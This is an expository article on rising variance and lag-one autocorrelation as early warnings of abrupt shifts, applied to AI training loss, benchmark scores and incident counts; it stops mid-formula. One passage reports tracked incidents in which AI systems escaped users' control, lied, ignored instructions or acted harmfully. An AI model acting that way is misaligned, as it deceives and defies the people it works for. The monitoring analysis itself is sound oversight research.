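# Rising variance and lag-one autocorrelation as early warnings of abrupt shifts in AI metrics, and how missing values and outliers distort them

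## Variance, lag-one autocorrelation and the AI metrics they might warn about

Early-warning signals are statistics that researchers track over time to judge whether a system is nearing an abrupt change. The two most common are variance, which measures how widely values scatter, and lag-one autocorrelation (AC1), which measures how closely each value resembles the one before it. Both tend to rise as a system near a balance point loses stability, because it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists have looked for this pattern in lakes and fish stocks, and climate scientists in records of ancient climates.

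AI developers keep similar logs of a model's error during training and its scores on tests, and after release various groups count reports of misbehaviour. Any of these metrics can undergo an abrupt shift, a change that is large and fast compared with the metric's earlier drift and fluctuations. A reliable warning would give a developer time to pause a training run or hold back a release. It is far from clear that variance and AC1 can provide one, because theorists developed the method for systems that fluctuate around a resting point, and a model in training keeps changing.

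### Computing the two statistics by hand

Suppose a log holds the eight values 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2. Their mean is 4, so their deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 1, 2, 2, 1, −1, −2.

Variance is the average squared deviation. Statisticians usually divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of values, to correct for having estimated the mean from the same data. The squares here add up to 20, so the variance is 20/7, or about 2.86. Many papers plot the standard deviation instead, which is the square root of the variance (here about 1.69) and rises and falls with it.

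For AC1, multiply each deviation by the next one. The seven products are 2, −1, 2, 4, 2, −1 and 2, and they add up to 10. Dividing by the sum of squares gives 10/20, so AC1 is 0.5. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, write the general formula as

AC1 = E[(z_t − μ)(z_{t+1} − μ)] / σ²

where z_t is the value at time t, μ the mean, σ² the variance, and E an average over the series. A result near 1 means that neighbouring values lie close together relative to the overall scatter. A result near 0 means that one value gives no linear hint of the next, and a negative result means that the series tends to zigzag.

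The same eight numbers in a different order, 6, 2, 5, 3, 3, 5, 2, 6, still have a variance of 2.86, but the products of neighbouring deviations now add up to −13 and AC1 drops to −0.65. Reordering changes AC1 but not variance, so a fault in a log can damage one statistic and leave the other nearly intact. Eight values are far too few for a serious estimate, because the AC1 of eight unrelated random numbers would vary by roughly 0.35 (one over the square root of eight) by chance alone. In practice, analysts compute each statistic in a window that moves along a much longer series, and a statistic tracked this way is an indicator.

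### Equilibrium, shocks and tipping points

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, explain the theory with a ball in a well. If the well is a bowl of thick syrup, a displaced ball creeps back to the bottom without overshooting. The bottom is an equilibrium, where the ball stays unless something disturbs it. A shock, such as a flick of the finger, displaces the ball. The recovery rate is how quickly that displacement then shrinks, and it is higher in a steeper bowl.

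Now someone slowly reshapes the bowl so that it grows shallower and one side sinks. For a long time nothing looks unusual, because the ball still rests near the same spot, but it takes longer to return after each flick. Eventually the hollow flattens out, nothing brings the ball back, and it slides into another hollow. The tipping point is the shape of the bowl at which this happens, and critical slowing down is the slowing recovery beforehand. If the flicks come faster than the ball can settle, their effects accumulate. The ball wanders farther from the bottom, which raises the variance, and its position at one moment is closer to its position a moment earlier, which raises AC1.

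Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, explain why recovery must slow near a threshold. At the threshold, the equilibrium is about to change from stable to unstable. It neither attracts nor repels, so the recovery rate is zero. Farther away the rate is positive, so in a system that changes continuously it must fall gradually to zero as the threshold approaches. The same argument applies to some thresholds where nothing collapses, and recovery can slow even where a system merely becomes more sensitive to outside conditions. Critical slowing down is therefore evidence of weakening stability, but telling whether a collapse lies ahead requires other knowledge.

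*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) shows the size of the effect in a simulated harvested population. With the maximum harvest rate set to 1, far from the tipping point, the population has a standard deviation of 0.016 and a correlation between successive states (AC1) of 0.76. At a rate of 2.6, close to the tipping point, the standard deviation is 0.091 and AC1 is 0.90. The variance is about thirty times larger, while AC1, which was already high, has risen only somewhat. Analysts look for a trend because no single value of either statistic marks danger.

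### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use for early warning. Robert Gilmore's 1981 book on catastrophe theory described "catastrophe flags", and van Nes and Scheffer credit Wissel with a 1984 proof that the recovery rate falls to zero at such thresholds in all continuous differential equations. Researchers made little use of this work for two decades. Then, around 2004, climate researchers proposed looking for slowing down in the ocean's circulation, and in 2006 Carpenter and Brock showed that variance rises before a modelled lake changes state.

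The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues brought this work together and made the approach widely known. It cited some evidence from real systems. One analysis found a significant rise in AC1 before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and another found rising variance in the brain's electrical activity minutes before an epileptic seizure.

Many fields have since tried the method. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied early-warning signals to real data. Ecology accounted for 43.6% of them, health for 22.6%, climate for 14.6%, the social sciences for 12% and the physical sciences for 7.6%. Variance and AC1 were the most common signals. About 68% of the studies reported success and only 3.4% reported failure, but the reviewers distrust this record because most of the studies looked backwards from a known tipping point and journals favour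 positive results. The survey is good evidence that the signals can occur before real transitions. It is much weaker evidence that someone monitoring a live series would have raised the alarm at the right time or avoided false alarms.

### Three AI metrics and their logs

*Training loss.* A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training loss measures how poor its predictions are. Each training step updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once, using a sample of the training data called a minibatch. The learning rate sets the size of the update. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from which training can resume.

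*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six openly released language models and their training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and its main training phase ran for 450,000 steps of about 33.5 million tokens each. Its log includes the loss at every step. The loss fell quickly at first and then very slowly. In the second part of the run, it averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps, 1.01 by step 50,000 and 0.98 at the end. Individual values fluctuate around this curve, partly because each minibatch contains different text.

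At step 84,114 of the first part, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 and reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high more than 400 steps after the climb began. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss, usually pass quickly, so this one was unusually long. The run then resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not jump on the second pass. Engineers call this return to an earlier checkpoint a rollback. It leaves two different records of the same steps, and an analyst has to decide which one to use in the series.

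Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers test a checkpoint on a benchmark and record a score, such as the percentage of correct answers. Testing takes time and computing power, so these series are short. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, and its public release of the largest model contains 68 checkpoints from all stages of training. A run with hundreds of thousands of loss values can therefore yield only a few dozen scores on a benchmark.

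Each score also has sampling error because the benchmark has a finite number of questions. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 500 independent questions correctly, its score will average 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, even if the model doesn't change. This error shrinks near 0% and 100%, so the variance of a score can change just because the score has moved. The best-known abrupt shift in such a score is grokking, in which a model's accuracy on unseen test problems stays poor long after it has fitted its training data and then rises suddenly.

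*Deployment incident rates.* Once a model is in use, the natural metric is the number of incidents per conversation, per user or per task. Outsiders rarely know how much a model is used, so public trackers tend to publish only counts. One tracker, the Loss of Control Observatory, belongs to Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience and is funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) summarizes the cases it collects as ones in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the count rose from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July. If incidents occurred independently at a steady rate, a monthly count averaging 158 would have a standard deviation of only about 13, so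 chance cannot explain the near-doubling.

The observatory relies on people who describe incidents on the social network X, as Eastern Eye (2026) reports, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. Its count could still rise because people use AI agents more, because they are more willing to post about them or because the agents behave worse. The AI Incident Database draws largely on press reports, and it can add incidents long after they happen. The 148 entries it added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from 2021. They also include a cluster of cases from Kosovo, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes to a deliberate search through earlier local coverage, prompted by reports of manipulated media around an election there. A series built from entry dates would therefore partly reflect when the editor looked for cases.

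### What the method needs

Variance and lag-one autocorrelation (AC1) can warn of a tipping point only if the system has an equilibrium, slowly approaches the point where it loses that equilibrium, and has its fluctuations recorded consistently along the way.

The equilibrium matters because both statistics are supposed to measure a system's recovery to it. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific assessment, also calls for independent evidence, from theory, models or past records, that the system can tip at all. Training loss has no fixed resting value, since it falls for as long as the model learns. An analyst can subtract the slow decline, but would still have to show that the remaining fluctuations return to an equilibrium. For incident counts, it is hard even to name what would bring the number back down after a high month.

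Variance and lag-one autocorrelation have time to rise when a system approaches a tipping point slowly. Scheffer and colleagues note that a transition may come without warning if a large shock hits a resilient system or if outside conditions change suddenly and permanently. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) points out that using a moving window also requires conditions to barely change in the time the system needs to recover. Recovery slows near the tipping point, so this requirement is hardest to meet when the warning matters most. AI developers often change conditions abruptly. Midway through the main training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, engineers changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's running statistics and raised the learning rate again from near zero. Releasing a new model to the public also abruptly changes the conditions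 behind incident counts.

Steady measurement is probably the easiest of these requirements to violate. Both the shocks and the instrument should keep roughly the same character throughout. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and AC1 can both rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point of this kind, if the noise driving it is correlated and changes over time. The choice of what to record also matters. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that stable motion in other directions can hide much of the growth in both statistics, which is a concern when a single loss value represents billions of parameters.

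Dakos and colleagues explain that when a less noisy sensor replaces an old one in a satellite record, AC1 rises and variance falls, even if the forest or ice sheet below is the same. When the two indicators move in opposite directions, that is a useful clue to such an artefact. Enlarging a benchmark halfway through a series of scores could have the same effect, because more questions mean less noise in each score. Incident counts may be harder to check this way. If a month of news coverage leads more people to post about their AI agents, the count rises and its fluctuations probably grow too, even if the agents behave the same way.

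## Why a weakening equilibrium raises both statistics

A short calculation based on the picture of the ball in the bowl gives formulas for variance and AC1. They also show what else can change these statistics, including several causes unrelated to an approaching tipping point.

### From a ball in a bowl to an AR(1) process

Let x be the state of a system and f(x) the speed at which it moves when nothing disturbs it. At an equilibrium, x*, the speed is zero. Very close to x* the curve f looks like a straight line, so the speed is roughly λ(x − x*), where λ is the slope of f at x*. Writing X for the deviation x − x* gives

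dX/dt = λX

When λ is negative, the system moves back towards its equilibrium and a deviation shrinks in proportion to exp(λt). The recovery rate is −λ. As the system nears its tipping point, λ climbs towards zero and recovery slows. (Some authors flip the sign, so that λ is positive for a stable system.)

Real systems also receive shocks. The simplest assumption is white noise, a stream of random pushes that have constant strength and are independent of one another. Adding it gives the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process,

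dX = λX dt + σ dW

where σ is the strength of the noise and dW is the random push during the brief interval dt.

A log contains readings at separate moments, say a time Δt apart. Between one reading and the next, the old deviation shrinks by a factor of exp(λΔt), and the pushes in between add up to a single random shock, ε. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, therefore treat the sampled series as an AR(1) process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

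X_{t+1} = aX_t + ε_t, with a = exp(λΔt)

Gradient descent near a minimum of the training loss follows a similar equation, which is one reason to think the theory might apply to AI training.

To find AC1, multiply both sides by X_t and average. The shock is independent of X_t, so their product averages to zero, and what remains on the right is a times the variance. Dividing by the variance gives

AC1 = a

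For the variance, note that the variances of independent quantities add up. If V is the variance of the series and s² the variance of the shocks, then V = a²V + s² once the series has settled down. Solving for V gives

V = s² / (1 − a²)

In continuous time the corresponding variance is −σ²/(2λ), as *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) sets out. Both expressions grow without limit as λ approaches zero. With shocks of variance 1, the numbers are:

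| a (equal to AC1) | Variance | Steps until half of a shock has died away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

Variance grows much faster than AC1 close to the tipping point because AC1 cannot exceed 1, while variance has no upper limit. But the formula is only approximate. In the harvested population that Scheffer and colleagues simulated, variance grew about thirtyfold, whereas in an AR(1) process with constant shocks and the same rise in AC1, it would have slightly more than doubled. The rest of the increase must come from something the linear formula leaves out, perhaps shocks whose effect depends on population size.

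AC1 also depends on the sampling interval. A system with an AC1 of 0.99 between consecutive steps has an AC1 of 0.90 if only every tenth value is logged, and 0.37 if only every hundredth is. The variance is the same in all three cases. An AC1 value therefore means little unless the sampling interval is known, and changing the interval halfway through a log would produce a false trend in AC1.

### How late the signs arrive

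How λ changes as the system approaches the tipping point depends on the kind of bifurcation. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which equilibria appear, vanish or change their stability. The standard model of a collapse is the fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, where the stable equilibrium at the bottom of the hollow meets the unstable one at the crest beside it, and both disappear.

Near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the parameter's remaining distance to the threshold. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* gives the rate as 2√d for a distance d, which makes the variance σ²/(4√d). The variance therefore doubles only after the parameter has covered three quarters of the distance, and it reaches ten times its starting value only when 1% of the distance is left. An unmistakable rise will usually appear only quite near the threshold.

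The expected rises in variance and autocorrelation are averages over many possible histories. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) shows that autocorrelation rises on average before folds and two related types of bifurcation. For one of these types, it also shows two individual simulated paths, one of which would have led an observer to the wrong prediction. An analyst with one training run or one series of incident counts has only a single path, which may not follow the average.

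### Abrupt shifts with and without a warning

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three causes of tipping: a bifurcation, noise, and a change too rapid for the system to follow. The derivation above covers only the bifurcation. It requires outside conditions to drift slowly and the system to recover much more slowly in the weakening direction than in all the others. Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to expect this difference in recovery speed in a given system.

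Some bifurcations happen without critical slowing down. In *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024) list the fold and the Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state starts to oscillate, among those that slowing down precedes. Their exceptions involve chaotic motion, which never repeats but stays within bounds. In an interior crisis the chaotic motion suddenly spreads over a larger region, and in a boundary crisis it suddenly ends. When Evers and colleagues simulated four competing species without noise, warning statistics still did well for most transitions, because the size and shape of the fluctuations changed beforehand. This mechanism is different from slowing down, and the AR(1) formulas don't predict whether the statistics will rise or fall.

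A single large shock can push even a resilient system out of its basin, the range of states from which it returns to equilibrium. Because the shocks are independent, earlier log entries contain no warning of such a shock.

A system can also switch between two basins that both stay stable when a run of ordinary shocks happens to push in the same direction. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, use a standard approximation in which the average wait before a switch is proportional to exp(ΔU/D), where ΔU is the height of the crest between the basins and D is the intensity of the noise. If that ratio falls from 10 to 5, the wait becomes about 150 times shorter. But if neither quantity changes, the chance of a switch is the same every day, and an indicator has no declining stability to detect.

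Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how such chance events can still look like successes for the method. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, keeping every parameter constant. In 1,000 runs, 266 populations collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings then measured the trend in variance and autocorrelation just before each collapse, using Kendall's τ, a score from −1 to 1 for how consistently a series rises. Many of the collapsed populations had a markedly stronger upward trend than the runs in general.

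A population crosses the threshold by chance only if it moves there quickly, through a string of losses. These losses make neighbouring values alike and far from the mean, so both statistics rise at the end of the record. The rise would have been little use as a forecast, because a population that has strayed part of the way is still pulled strongly back and will probably recover. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold, none of the 266 estimates indicated an approach.

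This adds to the doubts about studies that look backwards from a known collapse. Looking for rising indicators only in training runs that ended in a loss spike would introduce the same bias, so the comparison should also include runs that did not spike.

### When conditions change too fast

The third cause in Ashwin and colleagues' list involves no loss of stability. Ritchie and Sieber compare it to a bowl that keeps its shape while someone slides it sideways. The ball trails behind the bottom of the bowl and goes over the rim if the bowl moves fast enough. In the simplest model that Ashwin and colleagues analyse, the distance it trails equals the bowl's speed divided by the recovery rate. With a recovery rate of 0.1 per day and a bowl that moves 2 units a day, that distance is 20 units, so the ball would go over a rim 15 units from the bottom. Climate researchers found this behaviour in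 a model of peat soils, which has a stable state at every fixed air temperature but releases carbon suddenly when warming exceeds a critical rate.

Variance and AC1 can rise before an escape even if the bowl never changes shape, though in principle they should not. Ritchie and Sieber tested this by moving the equilibrium at slightly less than the critical speed, so that the ball needed noise to escape. At the moment of fastest movement, AC1 had barely begun to climb, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The most likely moment of escape came later still. Both statistics probably rose before it because the ball had been carried up the side of the bowl, where the pull towards the bottom is weaker. The lead time is short, and Ritchie and Sieber calculated the statistics from the whole distribution of possible outcomes, so a single log would give much rougher estimates.

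Changing a parameter faster also shortens the warning before a genuine bifurcation. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, studied this in a duct with an electrically heated wire mesh, where the air breaks into strong, regular oscillations when the heater power is high enough. They raised the heater voltage at a range of steady rates and set the alarm at an AC1 of 0.4. The time between the alarm and the onset of the oscillations was proportional to the rate raised to the power −0.76, so doubling the rate cut the warning time by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 83%.

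Faster changes also delayed the onset. At 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations began only when the heater was about 470 watts past the threshold. The alarm came at a heater power well below that of the onset, but the power was rising so fast that there was little time to act.

Variance gave almost no early warning in this experiment because it rose steeply only when the oscillations did. Earlier studies had found variance a better warning than AC1. The difference may be due to the system. The quiet signal in the duct was mostly uncorrelated noise, with an AC1 near zero, and AC1 rose as a faint rhythm emerged. A metric that collapses without oscillating first might behave differently.

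### When both statistics fall before a shift

If the sides of a bowl move closer together while its rim stays at the same height, the walls become steeper, so a ball inside returns to the bottom faster and strays less. The ball also has a shorter distance to travel to the rim. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) shows that this combination lowers the variance and the autocorrelation while making an escape more likely.

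If the bowl narrows evenly to half its width, the recovery rate quadruples. With the noise unchanged, the variance falls to a quarter, and an AC1 of 0.9 would fall to about 0.66. The chance of an escape within a given period rises to what it used to be for a period four times as long.

Titus and colleagues illustrate this with a species that is losing territory to a competitor. As its territory shrinks, its normal population and the threshold below which it dies out both fall, and the gap between them narrows. In 5,000 simulated runs, the variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and every population died out within 871 units of time. An observer who knew only the theory of critical slowing down would have concluded that the species was becoming safer.

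Falling variance and AC1 are not a reliable alarm either, because they also fall when the bowl becomes deeper as well as narrower, and the system may then be more stable. If the bowl narrows while its bottom flattens, the opposing effects may cancel out and leave no trend. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs some knowledge of how far away the rim is, which variance and AC1 don't provide.

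### Stronger and more persistent shocks

Changes in the noise can look like a loss of stability. Doubling the typical size of the shocks, s, quadruples the variance, s²/(1 − a²). AC1 does not change, because it equals a, which does not depend on the size of the shocks. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, conclude that an analyst needs to see both statistics rise, even when the noise is white.

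A rise in both is still not proof, because successive shocks may resemble one another. Boettner and Boers model this by making the noise an AR(1) process too, with its own coefficient ρ. The AC1 of the system then becomes

AC1 = (a + ρ) / (1 + aρ)

so it rises with ρ even if a is constant. The variance also rises. The table below starts from a system with a = 0.5 and independent shocks of variance 1, and changes one thing at a time. In the last row, the new random part of each shock still has a variance of 1.

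| What changes | Variance | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Recovery slows (a = 0.9) | 5.26 | 0.90 |
| Recovery quickens (a = 0.25) | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| Shocks double in size | 5.33 | 0.50 |
| Shocks become correlated (ρ = 0.6) | 3.87 | 0.85 |

The last row closely resembles slowing recovery, although the system returns to equilibrium just as fast as it did at the start. Waves of press attention that last several months could produce the same pattern in monthly counts of AI incidents by making neighbouring months more alike.

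Boettner and Boers simulated a linear system with no tipping point, raised ρ steadily from 0 to 0.6, and tested for significant upward trends in variance and AC1. Both statistics gave false alarms in nearly 100% of cases. The trends were real but came from the noise, and longer series gave more false alarms because the extra data made the trends easier to detect.

Correlation in the noise does less harm if it stays constant. Bernuzzi, Kuehn and Morr (2025) prove in *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* that the usual warning signs survive in systems spread out over space when the noise has a short, fixed memory (red noise). If that memory changes, warnings can be false or muted. Even when it is fixed, a strongly correlated series contains less independent information, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* finds that analysts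 then need longer windows. For some kinds of noise with a longer memory, the variance can fail to show its characteristic growth before the tipping point (*Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations*, 2021).

A partial remedy is to estimate the recovery rate and the memory of the noise separately. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, do this by fitting a model to the autocorrelation at several lags, or to the strength of the fluctuations at different frequencies. They tested both methods on 5,000 random combinations of settings in which the noise changed over time, generating one series with a falling recovery rate and one with a constant rate for each combination. When the data ran all the way to the tipping point, the new methods distinguished the two almost perfectly. Variance performed worst, and AC1 somewhat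 better.

Every method did worse when given only the first 60% of the approach to the shift, but the new methods still did much better than the others. Collecting more data over that same period hardly improved the performance of variance and lag-one autocorrelation, because the problem was changing noise rather than too few readings.

Morr and Boers also applied their methods to a climate model's simulation of the Western Sahara turning from savanna to desert about 6,000 years ago. Variance and AC1 both rose before the shift, and Morr and Boers used their new estimates to attribute the rise to a real weakening of the vegetation's recovery. This conclusion assumes that the noise loses its memory faster than the system recovers. The autocorrelation can't show which rate is faster, because swapping the two rates in the equations for red noise leaves the autocorrelation at every lag unchanged.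 The assumption is plausible for vegetation that responds to rainfall, but an analyst of training loss or incident counts would have to justify it separately.

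## From a logged series to an alarm

Someone watching a live log needs a rule that turns variance and AC1 into a decision. The usual rule is an algorithm with six steps:

1. Detrend the series, which means subtracting its slow drift so that only the fluctuations remain.
2. Choose a window length, often half the length of the series.
3. Compute variance and AC1 inside the window, move the window forward by one value, and repeat until it reaches the latest entry.
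4. Measure how consistently each indicator rises, usually with Kendall's τ.
5. Generate many surrogates, which are artificial series that resemble the detrended log but have constant stability, and repeat steps 3 and 4 on each.
6. Raise the alarm if the log's τ is higher than that of, say, 95% of the surrogates.

In their 2012 guide, Dakos and colleagues tried this on a simulated population that collapsed at about step 970 as its harvest rate rose. They used the values before the collapse, windows of 485 values and 1,000 surrogates. The τ of AC1 was 0.94, and at most one of the surrogates had a τ that high. For the standard deviation, about 7% of the surrogates had a τ at least as high as the original series, so a 5% threshold would have missed the signal even though the simulation was designed to collapse. The test was also easier than live monitoring, because the date of the collapse was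 known and the series ended just before it.

### Removing the drift but not the signal

A drift makes neighbouring values alike, so it raises AC1 even if the fluctuations around it are uncorrelated. Suppose the fluctuations are white noise with a variance of 1, and the analyst fails to remove a straight-line drift that spans two standard deviations of the noise across the window. The drift's values are spread evenly over a range of 2, so their variance is 2²/12, or 1/3, and the total variance is 4/3. Neighbouring values share the drift but not the noise, so their covariance is about 1/3. AC1 is then (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25, although the AC1 of the fluctuations is zero. With a drift of four standard deviations it would be 0.57.

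A drift of constant slope left after detrending inflates variance and autocorrelation by the same amount in every window, so it creates no trend in either indicator. But if the drift steepens, both indicators rise without any loss of stability. Training loss usually falls steeply at first and then flattens, so in a badly detrended loss log both indicators would start too high and decline, which could hide a real rise.

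Detrending can also remove too much. Subtracting a five-point moving average from white noise cuts its variance from 1 to 0.8 and its AC1 from 0 to −0.3. It also removes much of the slow fluctuation that critical slowing down produces. Dakos and colleagues normally used a smoother 10% as wide as the series, but also tried widths from 5 to 200 steps. With narrow smoothers, the standard deviation sometimes fell as the collapse approached.

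In live monitoring, the newest point has neighbours on only one side, but most smoothers use values on both sides of each point. If the analyst smooths the whole series again each day, new entries change the old indicator values. Detrending separately inside each window avoids these changes, and Dakos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave much the same results.

### How long the window should be

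For an AR(1) process, an AC1 estimated from n values has a standard error of roughly √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the true AC1. With a = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.19, so estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 would both be unremarkable. The relative standard error of the variance is roughly √((2/n) × (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)).

| Values in window | Error of AC1 (a = 0.5) | Error of AC1 (a = 0.9) | Error of variance (a = 0.5) | Error of variance (a = 0.9) |
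|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 13% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4% | 10% |

As recovery slows, AC1 becomes easier to estimate, while variance becomes harder to estimate. The formulas assume a window much longer than the system's memory, so the errors for 20 values at a = 0.9 are only a rough guide. Short windows also underestimate AC1 on average, by a little more than 0.1 when a = 0.5 and n = 20. This bias matters less if the window length stays fixed.

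These errors determine the minimum amount of data needed. Detecting a rise in AC1 from 0.5 to 0.7 at two standard errors requires two separate windows of about 126 values each. A loss log with hundreds of thousands of steps is long enough, but the 68 public checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model are too few, because a window covering half of them would contain 34 benchmark scores and give a standard error of 0.15.

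Longer windows reduce the noise but hide more of the rise by averaging over it. If a parameter moves at a steady speed towards a fold, the formula for the variance near a fold implies that the average variance over the second half of the approach is only 2.4 times the average over the first half. If each window covers a tenth of the approach, the average variance in the last window is about six times that in the first. A short window would therefore show the late rise much better, if it held enough values to measure it.

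Because no single window length is correct, Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the series and many widths of the smoother. AC1 rose significantly in every combination. Comparing many settings is a useful check on a finished analysis, but it also makes it easy to keep only those that show the strongest trend. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, warn that trying many settings increases the number of false alarms. They recommend limiting the choices and basing them on independent information, such as how quickly the system is known to respond to a disturbance. For AI training, a developer could choose the settings using old runs and keep them unchanged for new ones.

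### Kendall's τ and overlapping windows

Kendall's τ compares every pair of values in a series. It subtracts the number of pairs in which the later value is lower from the number in which it is higher, then divides by the total number of pairs. A series that always rises has a τ of 1. For the indicator values 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

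The score depends only on the order of the values. An AC1 that rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 gets a perfect score, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with large swings may get a mediocre one, so it makes sense to look at the size of the rise as well.

The standard significance test for τ assumes that the values are independent, but values from a moving window are strongly dependent. In the example with 970 values, each window shares 484 of its 485 entries with the next. A few unusually large fluctuations enter the window, stay for hundreds of steps and then leave, so the indicator drifts slowly up or down even when the system has not changed. The test counts each small step in that drift as separate evidence.

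In *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026) simulated series with constant memory, estimated that memory in windows a quarter as long as the series, and recorded the τ that only 5% of the series exceeded. For series of 1,000 values, that threshold was 0.55. The textbook formula, applied to the same 750 window positions as if they were independent, gives about 0.04, so an analyst using it would often raise false alarms.

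Using a longer series did not lower the threshold, which was 0.52 for 200 values and 0.54 for 500. This is probably because the windows grew with the series, so only four could fit without overlapping at either length.

Surrogates solve this problem because their windows overlap in exactly the same way. Dakos and colleagues produced theirs by fitting an ARMA model and running it with new random shocks. An ARMA model extends the AR(1) process by letting each value depend on several earlier values and shocks. Another method keeps the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency but randomizes their timing. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) states that a positive τ does not show that a system is nearing a transition until a comparison with surrogates has confirmed its significance.

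A live monitor repeats the test as data arrive, so it needs one more correction. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but no simple formula gives it. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) runs the whole sequence of tests on surrogates and chooses a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm at the intended level.

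### What the surrogates leave out

A log can beat 95% of its surrogates because the system is losing stability, or because the surrogates lack some other feature of the log. Rietkerk and colleagues give the example of an instrument that records a signal only above a threshold, as an ice core records summer melting only when the temperature passes the melting point. They simulated plain noise around a level that stayed flat and then rose. As more of the signal crossed the threshold, variance and AC1 increased significantly, even though stability had not changed. Incident trackers may have a similar threshold if people report only misbehaviour they consider serious or newsworthy.

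A single large disturbance can also produce false signals in many places at once. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate model's simulation of the 150 years around the Samalas eruption of 1257, one of the largest of the past ten thousand years. AC1 rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. Neighbouring places have similar weather, so false alarms come in clusters and can cover far more than the 5% of the surface expected on average from a 5% test. Rietkerk and colleagues calculated that in a period with such an eruption, at least 30% of the surface would have to show a rise before the overall result was significant, and neither measure reached that threshold. A developer who monitors hundreds of related statistics from one training run faces the same difficulty.

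For training runs, the best surrogates may be logs of earlier runs that had the same changes in learning rate or data mixture but no abrupt shift. These logs contain the effects of those changes, which a fitted ARMA model does not account for. Ecologists rarely have this option. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that laboratory experiments can compare a deteriorating population with controls, while a warning in the field has to work on a single series.

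Even a significant trend doesn't show how likely a tipping point is. Rietkerk and colleagues show this with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In one version the circulation collapses at a tipping point, and in the other it weakens smoothly and reversibly. Variance and AC1 rose significantly in both. They then considered a hypothetical observed τ of 0.3, which was significant at the 5% level when compared with random noise. In their simulations, that value was about five times as likely in the version without a tipping point, presumably because a real approach tends to produce a stronger trend. If experts had considered the smooth version twice as likely beforehand, the probability of an approaching tipping point would be 8.7%.

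Rietkerk and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but the rarity of shifts alone can have a similar effect. Suppose one window in fifty comes before an abrupt shift, and an alarm sounds in 60% of those windows and 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in five would then be right. That may be good enough if each alarm only triggers an extra checkpoint, but probably not if it pauses a large training run.

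### Two estimates that agree by construction

Some analysts check their results by estimating the recovery rate twice, once from AC1 and once from variance. With one time step between readings, the AR(1) formulas give a = exp(λ) and a² = 1 − s²/V, where s² is the variance of the shocks and V the variance of the series. Solving each for λ gives the two estimates that Liu and colleagues study:

λ_AC1 = log(AC1)

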